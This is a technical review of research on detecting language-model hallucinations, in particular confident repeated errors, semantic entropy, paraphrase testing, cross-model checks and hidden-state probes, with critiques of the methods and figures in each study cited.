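A model might repeat an error because it never learned the right answer. To exclude that explanation, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions the model could answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Knowledge.** The model answers a question six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times at temperature 0.5. The researchers count the answer as known only if all six replies match it exactly.
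2. **Error.** They put the same question in a longer prompt. One version begins with a child asking for help with a school project. Another tells a story about two students, Alice and Bob, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model's most likely answer is now wrong, it has made an error despite knowing the answer.
3. **Certainty.** They measure certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, or by semantic entropy. An error is "certain" if it passes the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones, calculated on equal numbers of each.

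Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, question set and measure. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

*HACK*, a later study by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), tried a wider range of prompts, some of which simply asked for accuracy. The models got 3% to 14% of the questions whose answers they knew wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful. The study puts the share of high-certainty cases at 9% to 43%. If that is a share of the errors, they make up at most about 6% of the questions a model knows.

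"Certain" overstates the model's confidence in some of these errors. For the base Mistral model with the child prompt, the threshold on first-token probability was 0.5, and about 20% of errors passed it. At temperature 1, a token with probability 0.5 would be drawn only about half the time, so ten samples would almost certainly reveal the uncertainty. The instruction-tuned Mistral is a better example of certainty, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Any threshold that doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones will leave some errors on the confident side, and Simhi and colleagues say that a different method of setting it could change the results.

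They also argue that these errors are a distinct kind, not just noise, because the same questions tend to produce them under both prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for equally large random sets of errors. But a model that answers a question confidently under one prompt will probably do so under the other, which would raise the overlap even if these errors were not a distinct kind.

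A model can pass the test of knowledge even if it sometimes answers wrongly. With a 0.9 chance of giving the right answer each time, it would get all five samples right 59% of the time. Such borderline cases seem rare, however. In *HACK*, only 3% to 5% of questions got between one and five right answers out of six.

Simhi and colleagues also checked the distinction by steering the model, adding a vector to its activations to push it towards truthful answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The difference supports their classification, although errors caused by a change of prompt may simply be easier to reverse.

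An agreement score on the longer prompt may miss these errors, but a user who also asks the plain question will, by construction, see a different answer in every case.

### Errors that carry over in long answers

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a July 2026 preprint by Kushal Chakrabarti, argues that sampling methods are worst at detecting these later errors.

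The preprint compares a model M with a stronger model O, which it calls the oracle. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x).

Averaging over the tokens with M's own probabilities as weights, the mean squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ).

The first part is the squared bias, where E[δ] is the average difference between M's probabilities and the oracle's. The second part is the variance, which the preprint calls risk. It is large when M overrates some tokens and underrates others.

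Suppose the text so far is "KRAS G12", M gives "D" a probability of 0.8 and "C" 0.2, and the oracle gives "D" 0.1 and "C" 0.9 (invented figures). Then δ is 2.08 for "D" and −1.50 for "C". The mean is 1.36, so the squared bias is 1.86 and the risk is 2.05. If the oracle agreed with M, both would be zero but M's entropy would still be 0.50 nats, so entropy can't show how far M is from the oracle.

Chakrabarti concludes that risk is the part of the error the model can't detect, because the model's entropy appears in the formula for bias but not in the formula for risk. This overstates the difference between the two, since nobody can calculate either one without the oracle's probabilities. Risk also falls to zero when M puts all its probability on one token. The error of a model that is completely certain of G12D is therefore all bias, so the preprint's main explanation doesn't cover the most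 extreme repeated errors.

The preprint tests models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. In the four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy, bias and risk all rose at the first false claim in an answer. Entropy then lost half of its rise within one token, while risk took three to five. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest of these models and 1.71 times as likely in the largest.

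In the same four models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were nearly four times as many of these later false claims as first ones.

The fall in entropy may come from the preprint's version of semantic entropy, which groups 25 fresh responses by their stance on the claim. A detail that follows from an invented premise may appear in none of them. All 25 would then count as neutral, and the entropy would be zero, even if the model had chosen the detail almost at random. The comparison also leaves out true claims at the same point in the answer. If their entropy falls as well, semantic entropy might rank later claims as accurately as earlier ones.

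The oracle is another source of uncertainty because, in most of the analyses, it is a larger model from the same family and may have learned some of the same falsehoods. If both models favour G12D, bias and risk will be small and the error will go undetected. Repeating the measurements with DeepSeek-V3 as the oracle gave the same broad pattern after the first false claim. Claude labelled the claims after checking them by web search, and nobody has yet compared its labels with human judgements.

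Chakrabarti also adjusted the token probabilities of six models from all three families to lower risk while holding bias constant. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. The preprint presents these reductions as an upper limit, not as the results of a practical method, because the adjustment uses the oracle's probabilities and the figures are for the best of several settings.

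Checking later claims without the earlier text might reveal some of these errors. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies keeps that text in the prompt, so an early false statement can influence the answers meant to test a later claim.

### Rewording the question

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how many errors persist when questions are reworded. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other factual questions, with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions such as "return a concise answer only", and five combinations of temperature and sampling rules. The paraphrases added no hints.

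With ten paraphrases, the models gave the right answer under at least one condition for 62% of the questions they first got wrong. For another 36%, they gave a confident wrong answer under every condition. For the remaining 2%, they never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once.

Rewording a question can therefore reveal many errors, but it doesn't show which answer to believe. For the typical question in the first group, only 17% of the paraphrases led Gemma to the right answer, and 13% led Llama to it. If paraphrases behaved like independent draws, ten of them would produce at least one right answer 84% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama, but a majority vote would still usually choose a wrong one.

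Kim and colleagues take a single right answer as evidence that the model has accessible knowledge. But ten paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings may give a model as many as 150 attempts, and some right answers could be lucky guesses. More attempts can only reduce the number of errors that persist in every attempt, so the 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that no rewording would correct.

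Allowing the model to express doubt made a larger difference. When the researchers added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know", the share of errors that were confident and wrong under every condition fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So for most errors that persisted after rewording, the model could produce a sign of doubt, but did so only when the prompt included that instruction.

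That sign may be weak, because a single "I don't know" under any condition puts an error in the uncertain group. To use it as a detector, a developer would also need to know how often the same instruction produces "I don't know" on questions the model normally gets right. The shares don't give that rate, because they cover only questions the model got wrong.

### A rival meaning of "confabulation"

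Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist in every variant without any expression of doubt. They call an error that some variant corrects a "semantic illusion", after an effect in psychology in which people who know that Noah built the ark often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. Their terms nearly reverse those of Farquhar and colleagues, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

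The two sets of terms don't line up exactly. Suppose a model's first answer to the sotorasib question is G12D:

| What further attempts produce | Term in this report | Kim and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| A mix of G12C and G12D | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| G12D for the original wording, G12C for a paraphrase | Repeated error | Semantic illusion |
| G12D for every wording and setting | Repeated error | Confabulation |
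| Different wrong answers, never G12C | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The last row matters when comparing results. A confabulation, as Kim and colleagues define it, is always wrong, but the wrong answer may differ each time, in which case an agreement score could easily detect it.

This may help explain why seven detectors based on uncertainty did about equally well on both types in the first test, missing 34% of these confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. After the researchers added the invitation to say "I don't know", the detectors missed 50% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. The 50% is an average for the few confabulations that remained, and miss rates varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Miss rates also don't show how many right answers the detectors flagged.

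Kim and colleagues report that detectors using internal activations found more of these confabulations than detectors using expressed or sampled uncertainty. Each group had only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to two groups, so the result can't show whether the activations or some other feature of the methods made the difference.

### Checking against a second model

SAC3, a 2023 method that Darshan and colleagues cite, combines paraphrasing with a comparison of different models' answers. The comparison can detect one model's repeated errors if the other models rarely make the same ones.

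Darshan and colleagues' results give some support for that. LLaDA and Dream answered the same 600 questions, and LLaDA made repeated errors on 275. Of those 275, Dream gave three different wrong answers to 181, repeated a wrong answer on 67, and gave at least one right answer to 27. For instance, asked about Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Disagreement within Dream's answers would therefore have cast doubt on about two-thirds of LLaDA's repeated errors.

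However, a user who distrusted LLaDA whenever Dream's answers varied would discard many correct answers. Dream's AUROCs on its varying errors imply that it also gave three different answers to about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions it got right, and to about two-fifths of those on the other two sets. Comparing LLaDA's answer directly with Dream's might work better, but the study doesn't report how often they matched.

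In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between different models' errors. They took questions that both models in a pair could answer and compared which ones each got wrong under the altered prompts. The overlap was between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. When one model got such a question wrong, a second model would often give the right answer.

The evidence is weaker for errors that come from the training data. *HACK* excludes them because both models can answer its questions correctly. Models trained on similar text may have learned the same misconceptions, but neither *HACK* nor *The Detectability Gap* reports how often two models give the same wrong answer, which is needed to settle this.

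## Probing experiments: correctness signals in hidden states

When a model repeats an error, the hidden states behind the wrong answer may still differ from those behind correct ones. Researchers who train probes to detect this difference usually find it. It is less clear whether the output also contains the same information, or whether a probe that works on a test's prewritten answers also works on answers the model generates.

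### How to build a probe

Researchers start with questions and answers that they have marked as right or wrong. They feed each question and answer to the model and save one hidden state, such as the vector at layer 20 for the last token of "KRAS G12D". Then they usually fit a logistic regression, which turns the vector into a probability that the answer is correct:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

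Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, w · h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of −0.8 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.5 (invented figures). Then w · h + b would be −0.8, and the probe would give the answer a 31% chance of being correct. Training changes only the probe's weights and constant, not the language model.

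A hidden state in Qwen2-7B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe can easily memorize a small training set. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and test the probe on questions that weren't in the training data. They hold out whole questions rather than individual answers because the probe could otherwise be tested on a question it had already seen with a different answer.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Penalizing large weights raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952. With randomly assigned labels, it was 0.500, which is chance level. They describe balancing right and wrong answers across the training and test data, but don't mention keeping all the answers to a question in the same split, so their scores may be slightly too high.

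The choice of layer strongly affects how well a probe works. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The best layer was roughly halfway to three-quarters of the way through the network in models with at least a billion parameters, but it was the last layer in the older, smaller GPT-2 models. Researchers should choose the layer using a separate set of questions, because picking the one that does best on the test questions inflates the result.

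The choice of token determines what the probe can predict. The hidden state at the end of the question can help predict whether the model will answer correctly, but it can't distinguish the answer G12C from G12D, whereas the hidden state at the end of the answer can.

The answers may come from the model or from a published test. Feeding the model a prewritten answer is called teacher forcing. Hidden states depend only on the text, so feeding a model its own earlier answer gives essentially the same states as generating it did. Teacher forcing affects the results when the prewritten answers differ from those the model would give.

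### Early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a network of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.952 for a well-tuned logistic regression.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023) tried to find the signal without labels. Their method pairs each statement with its opposite and searches for a direction in the hidden states that classifies one as true and the other as false. Properties other than truth could also fit this pattern, and later results have varied. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Cho and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.85 with this method, while Lee and colleagues got an average of 0.56.

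In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to a question. They found that probes trained on one dataset often failed on another.

### Predicting disagreement from one answer

Labelling answers as right or wrong takes work. *Semantic Entropy Probes* avoids this by training a probe to predict whether a model's samples would disagree. The procedure is:

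1. The model gives its most likely answer to a question, and a program saves the hidden state at the end of the question or the answer.
2. The model samples ten more answers at temperature 1, and the program computes their discrete semantic entropy.
3. The program labels each question's entropy "high" or "low", with the cut-off that leaves the least variation within the two groups.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict this label from the hidden state.

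After training, the probe needs only one answer from the model, or none if it reads the hidden state at the end of the question. It predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set, and did only slightly worse before the model had answered. The highest scores, on BioASQ, probably came partly from recognizing yes-no questions, where answers can differ in few ways.

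Another test gives better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. When the researchers added passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on prompts with passages.

The paper then used these probes to detect wrong answers and compared them with probes trained on correctness. The two kinds scored within 3 AUROC points of each other on the question sets they were trained on. On new question sets, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher, perhaps because the correctness probes had learned which topics in the training data the model got wrong. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

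Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats consistently, and a probe trained to predict it has the same weakness. An error that appears in all ten samples gets the same "low" training label as a consistently correct answer, so a perfect probe would score the two alike. An imperfect probe might flag some repeated errors because the questions resemble others on which the model's answers vary, but training counts those flags as mistakes. Cho and colleagues report that probes they trained on correctness separated right from wrong answers, but probes they trained on entropy did not.

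### Ranking the answers to one question

*Inside-Out* asks whether a model's hidden states rank possible answers better than its outputs do. Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that scoring method. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than any external score, by more than chance would explain.

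One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
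| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", and P(True) gives that answer 0.941. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. A perfect ranking within one question doesn't guarantee that a single threshold will separate right from wrong answers across many questions. P(True) also scores slightly lower because its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" earns no credit under the definition.

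The full study used about 1,700 questions per model, on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model gave its most likely answer to every question and then 1,000 sampled answers at temperature 1. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. If the reference answer never appeared in the samples, the researchers added it to the list.

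The internal score came from a logistic regression probe that they trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They used only questions for which the model's most likely answer was right. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to recognize whether the model could answer questions on the subject correctly, instead of whether a particular answer was correct. The three external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

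The probe had a higher K than the best external score for all three models and all four subjects. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, an increase from 0.50 to 0.70). It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

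Luck could explain some of these cases when there are few wrong answers, as with the Volvo B58. But for the questions about spouses, the study's counts imply more than 200 distinct answers per question on average, so a random score would rarely put the right one first. The probe might also score a reference answer higher because it is a clean name from a database, while some sampled answers are badly worded. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this.

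Choosing the sample that the probe ranked first improved accuracy only modestly, to 23.7% from 21.2% for the models' most likely answers. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of questions, and the probe ranked a wrong sample first on nearly half of those. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

### How much of the gap comes from training?

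The probe was trained on 4,000 labelled answers, while the three external scores used none. The 40% gap also depends on how close these three scores are to the best possible external score.

One of the main advantages labels can give a probe is learning which topics are difficult, but that couldn't help here because K compares answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues also removed overlaps between the training and test questions, and halving the training data made little difference.

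But a probe can still learn from its labels what correct answers tend to look like. In the Volvo example, choosing answers that share a word with the question would also score 8/8. Spouses often share a surname, so a similar rule might help there too. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the whole reference answer, but kept those with a partial match, such as the Volvo question. A classifier trained on the question and answer text could learn these patterns and would also be an output-based method, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't test one.

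Another possibility is to train a classifier on all three external scores together. A better prompt for P(True) could also change the result. P(True) beat the other external scores in every test, and Llama's gap is only 14% because P(True) performed well on that model. The prompt used here had no worked examples, so a different one might reduce Gemma's gap as well.

The 40% gap measures the advantage of one trained probe over three untrained scores, so a better external score would narrow it and a better probe would widen it. The gap is good evidence that the hidden states contain usable information about which answer is correct, but weaker evidence that no output-based method could find that information.

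### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

The advantage of probes seems to depend on the kind of question. Cho and colleagues tested probes on TruthfulQA by giving the models a correct and an incorrect prewritten answer to each question. On unseen questions, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across the 11 models. Semantic entropy scored 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes in the same analysis.

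That comparison is hard to interpret because semantic entropy normally scores the question, so it would give both answers in each pair the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. The 0.58 must have come from a different setup, such as grading generated answers or including the prewritten answer in the prompt, but it's unclear from the description which was used. If the method scored generated answers, it was tested on a different task from the probe.

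P(True) is a fairer comparison because it scores a particular answer, as the probe does. Cho and colleagues compared it with a simple probe on Qwen2-7B. Using labelled examples, they averaged the hidden states for right and wrong answers separately, within a small set of directions that best tracked correctness. They then scored each new answer by which average its hidden state was closer to.

| Question set | P(True) | Distance to the two averages |
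|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The two methods score nearly the same on the ordinary questions but very differently on the misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat the mistake when asked to check it. The size of the gap is uncertain because another comparison in the paper gives P(True) an AUROC of 0.64 on TruthfulQA with the same model. The paper tested only one model on all four sets.

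The result also can't confirm that the model internally registers the myths as false. The probe was trained on TruthfulQA's labels, so it may have learned how that test words its wrong answers. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone had an AUROC of only 0.54. They also tested reworded answers, but the rewording kept the original words and added phrases such as "Simply put", so this test can't rule out that the probe learned the benchmark's wording.

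The near-tie on ordinary questions seems to conflict with *Inside-Out*, in which probes beat P(True) on plain facts. The wrong answers may explain the difference. In *Inside-Out*, most of them, such as "BMW", were sampled from the model itself and so were already plausible to it. Test writers chose the wrong answers in SciQ and CommonsenseQA, and a model may easily reject many of those when asked. The *Inside-Out* questions also covered more obscure subjects.

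### Steering and erasure

If the direction a probe finds affects what the model writes, changing the hidden states along it should change the answers. Cho and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-7B by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden states at one layer while the model answered 617 questions. The error rate was 56% with unchanged hidden states, 61% with the strongest push towards wrong answers, and 52% with the strongest push towards right ones, for a reported total effect of 9.1 percentage points. Changing the hidden states along random directions had almost no effect. Across six models, the total effect of the probe's direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

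A program graded these answers by checking whether they shared more words with TruthfulQA's right answers or its wrong ones. Steering could therefore have improved the score partly by changing the model's wording.

In the erasure test, one direction was removed from the hidden states of five models, and a new probe was trained on what remained. Its AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. Lee and colleagues got a similar result, 0.499, after removing the direction that connects the average right answer to the average wrong one.

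This collapse is less informative than it sounds. Removing the direction between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers makes those averages equal. The best a logistic regression can then do on its training data is give every answer the same probability, however complicated the original difference was. After another method removed 32 directions one after another, Cho and colleagues' probes still had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.75. The erasure tests also measured only what a probe could detect. Establishing what the signal represents would require evidence about whether erasure changes the models' answers.

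### Moving a probe to other questions

A probe that works on one set of questions often fails on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They then trained on three of the four sets together and tested on the remaining one. These are some of the AUROCs, with the last two columns averaged over the three other sets:

| Model | TruthfulQA only, tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA only, tested on other sets | Three sets, tested on the remaining one |
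|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Joint training worked well for the instruction-tuned models, which had at least a billion parameters, but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The smaller models also lacked instruction tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

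Cho and colleagues argue that each dataset has a correctness signal, but in a different direction. On HaluEval, another set of right and wrong answers, the TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, so they often ranked wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher. But even the smallest GPT-2 model, which is unlikely to know enough facts to separate the answers that well, reached 0.977, so HaluEval's wrong answers probably differ from its right ones in ways that take little knowledge to detect.

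Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, had less success with joint training. They trained probes on two of three question sets, using answers from Gemma 3 12B, and tested them on the third. The AUROC on the held-out set was 0.55 for trivia, 0.51 for medical questions and 0.57 for school mathematics. These sets differ more in format than Cho and colleagues' do, so the probes may have needed more varied training data. A developer can't assume that adding a second dataset will make a probe work on new kinds of questions.

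### Answers the model generates itself

The high scores on TruthfulQA come from prewritten answers, and two small experiments suggest that such probes do much worse on the model's own answers. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2-7B with prewritten answers to CommonsenseQA. Its AUROC was 0.957 on other prewritten answers but 0.688 on answers the model had chosen itself. Lee and colleagues report a larger drop on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.943 to 0.477. The direction separating right from wrong answers was also almost unrelated in the two settings.

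A probe trained on prewritten answers could partly measure how unexpected an answer is, because a prewritten wrong answer may be one the model would never generate. That can't be the whole explanation, since a direct measure of how improbable the tokens were averaged an AUROC of only 0.59 on TruthfulQA in Lee and colleagues' main tests.

These drops show that a probe may not carry over, not that the model's own answers lack a signal. A fairer test is to train on generated answers from the start, as Mrykhin and Malykh did with three Qwen3 models. They also tried adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input and training them together with the probe, a method they call PEP:

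| Model | Method | Trivia | School mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Ordinary probe | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| | PEP | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| | PEP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| | PEP | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Most of these scores are well above chance, so hidden states help predict errors in generated answers. But the ordinary probes score far below the 0.95 that Lee and colleagues report for prewritten answers. PEP's improvement is partly a different kind of evidence, because the added vectors change the hidden states and may make the network compute something about the answer that it otherwise wouldn't.

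Much of the signal may be about the question rather than the answer. When Mrykhin and Malykh applied PEP before the model had answered, it still beat the ordinary probe applied after the answer in eight of the nine combinations. A hidden state from before the answer can reflect how hard the question is for the model, but not which answer will be sampled. The AUROCs also don't measure incremental gain.

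Mrykhin and Malykh also had models read trivia answers from other models. Each probe generally worked best on answers from the model it was trained on. But for a given set of answers, the best probe was usually the one built on Qwen3 32B, the largest model, even when a different model had written them. That probe had no access to the other model's hidden states, so it must have relied on the text and Qwen3 32B's own knowledge. At least for trivia, a probe can therefore find many errors without detecting any internal sign of uncertainty in the model that made them.

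## Controlled comparisons: what hidden states add to the full output

A probe can detect most of a model's errors and still add little for someone who already has the output. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 100 errors. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe catches 80 of them and an output-based detector catches 85. If both catch the same 78 errors, the probe adds only two. A weaker probe that caught 30 errors would add more if 15 of them were repeated errors that the output-based detector missed.

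Many probing studies don't measure this overlap. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether a model's program will pass its tests. The baseline uses only prompt length and scores 0.657. Prompt length alone therefore can't explain the probe's result, but a classifier that used the prompt's wording, the finished program and its token probabilities might have done as well.

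The incremental gain does account for the overlap, because it compares an output-based detector with and without hidden states.

### Five blocks of output

Li, Ma and Wang measured this gain for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks, one multiple choice and one recall. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its identifier from a public catalogue, such as "CWE-79". A response counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real but wrong identifier counts as correct.

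Each model produced about 8,700 usable recall responses and answered about 1,750 multiple-choice questions. The output baseline combines five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, meaning the identifiers or the chosen letter
- its surface form, such as length and layout
- the text of the response or of the chosen option
- token probabilities and agreement across samples, plus stated confidence in the recall task
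- the prompt

The procedure has four steps:

1. A logistic regression learns to predict errors from each block separately.
2. A second-level logistic regression combines the five scores. It learns from scores on answers that the first-level classifiers hadn't trained on, which stops it from trusting a block that merely memorized its training data.
3. Another classifier learns to predict errors from a hidden state about 70% of the way through the network. A new second-level regression combines its score with the other five.
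4. Both combined detectors score the same held-out questions, and the difference in AUROC is the gain.

| Model and task | Output alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
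| Llama, multiple choice, with its full response | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The 95% confidence interval for each gain is above zero, so hidden states added something in every case. The probes on the recall task had the highest AUROCs but added the least.

The last two rows show how much the gain depends on what the baseline includes. The original baseline used only the text of the chosen option. Qwen usually replied to a multiple-choice question with a single letter, while Llama wrote an explanation, typically about 900 characters long. Adding the explanation to the baseline reduced Llama's gain by about a third, so some of what the hidden states seemed to add was available in the text.

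Leaving out more of the output has a larger effect. Without token probabilities and agreement across samples, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain rose to 0.257, nearly nine times the original figure. Reporting only the gain would make this look like an improvement, even though the combined detector also got worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825.

On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, part of the 0.029 gain from adding hidden states to the full output reflects an imperfect way of combining the five output blocks. The block containing token probabilities and sample agreement scored 0.826 by itself, slightly better than all five together. Hidden states plus the full output beat that block by 0.023.

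### The ceiling and the identifiers

Qwen's baseline of 0.989 on the recall task leaves room for a gain of only 0.011, so gains are easier to compare as shares of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. That share is about 14% for both models on recall. On multiple choice, it is about 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama with its full response included. The two tasks look similar by this measure, although the confidence interval for Qwen's recall gain corresponds to a range of about 5% to 25%. Li, Ma and Wang planned a formal comparison of the tasks, but their program used the wrong predictions, so it produced no valid result.

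The baseline is so high mainly because of the identifiers, since a classifier that used only them had an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The researchers kept each prompt's responses in the same split, but the same identifier could still appear in both the training and test data. If Qwen invented the same identifier for several prompts, the classifier could learn from the labels that the identifier was false. This is a legitimate way to detect errors, but it doesn't show that the response contained any sign of doubt.

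The researchers couldn't fully separate the identifiers, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the responses into one group. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on one set at a time, with new labels and hidden states for each. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809, and the gain rose to 0.029. The new labels make this a somewhat different task, but the result suggests that the gain on the original task was tiny partly because the baseline could recognize familiar identifiers.

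A stronger probe didn't change the main result much. Turning each identifier into a statement that it existed, and probing the hidden states for that statement, raised the probe's AUROC from 0.944 to 0.978. The gain rose from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

The comparison could understate or overstate what hidden states add. It uses hidden states from one layer and mostly linear classifiers, so a better probe might increase the gain. But the text classifiers only count words and short sequences of characters, so they wouldn't detect an explanation that contradicts the answer it accompanies. The baseline leaves out semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and both tasks come from the same field.

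The study also can't show whether the gain comes from repeated errors, because the reported gains are averages over all errors, including those on which the samples disagree. Li, Ma and Wang planned to measure the gain separately for identifiers with high and low token probabilities, to see whether hidden states help when the output looks confident, but a fault in the probability data made that analysis uninterpretable.

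*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results for Ouro, a model that runs its data through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to token probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.530 to 0.683. For responses that hadn't stated an answer within 48 tokens, hidden states scored 0.758 and surface features 0.515, though only 45 of those 412 responses were wrong. But hidden states didn't beat every method of reading the visible text in comparisons between answers to different questions.

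In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by about 3 percentage points or less over the best prompt features, which is within the noise. They were 7.4 points better than a word-based classifier at predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. This difference makes sense because a refusal is the model's own behaviour, while the truth of an answer depends on facts the model may not represent. But both baselines used only the prompt, so the 7.4 points don't measure a gain over the full output.

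### Benchmarks that give away the answer

A comparison can also fail because the test data contain clues that wouldn't exist in normal use. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, running all of them on Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller selection on 11 other open-weight models.

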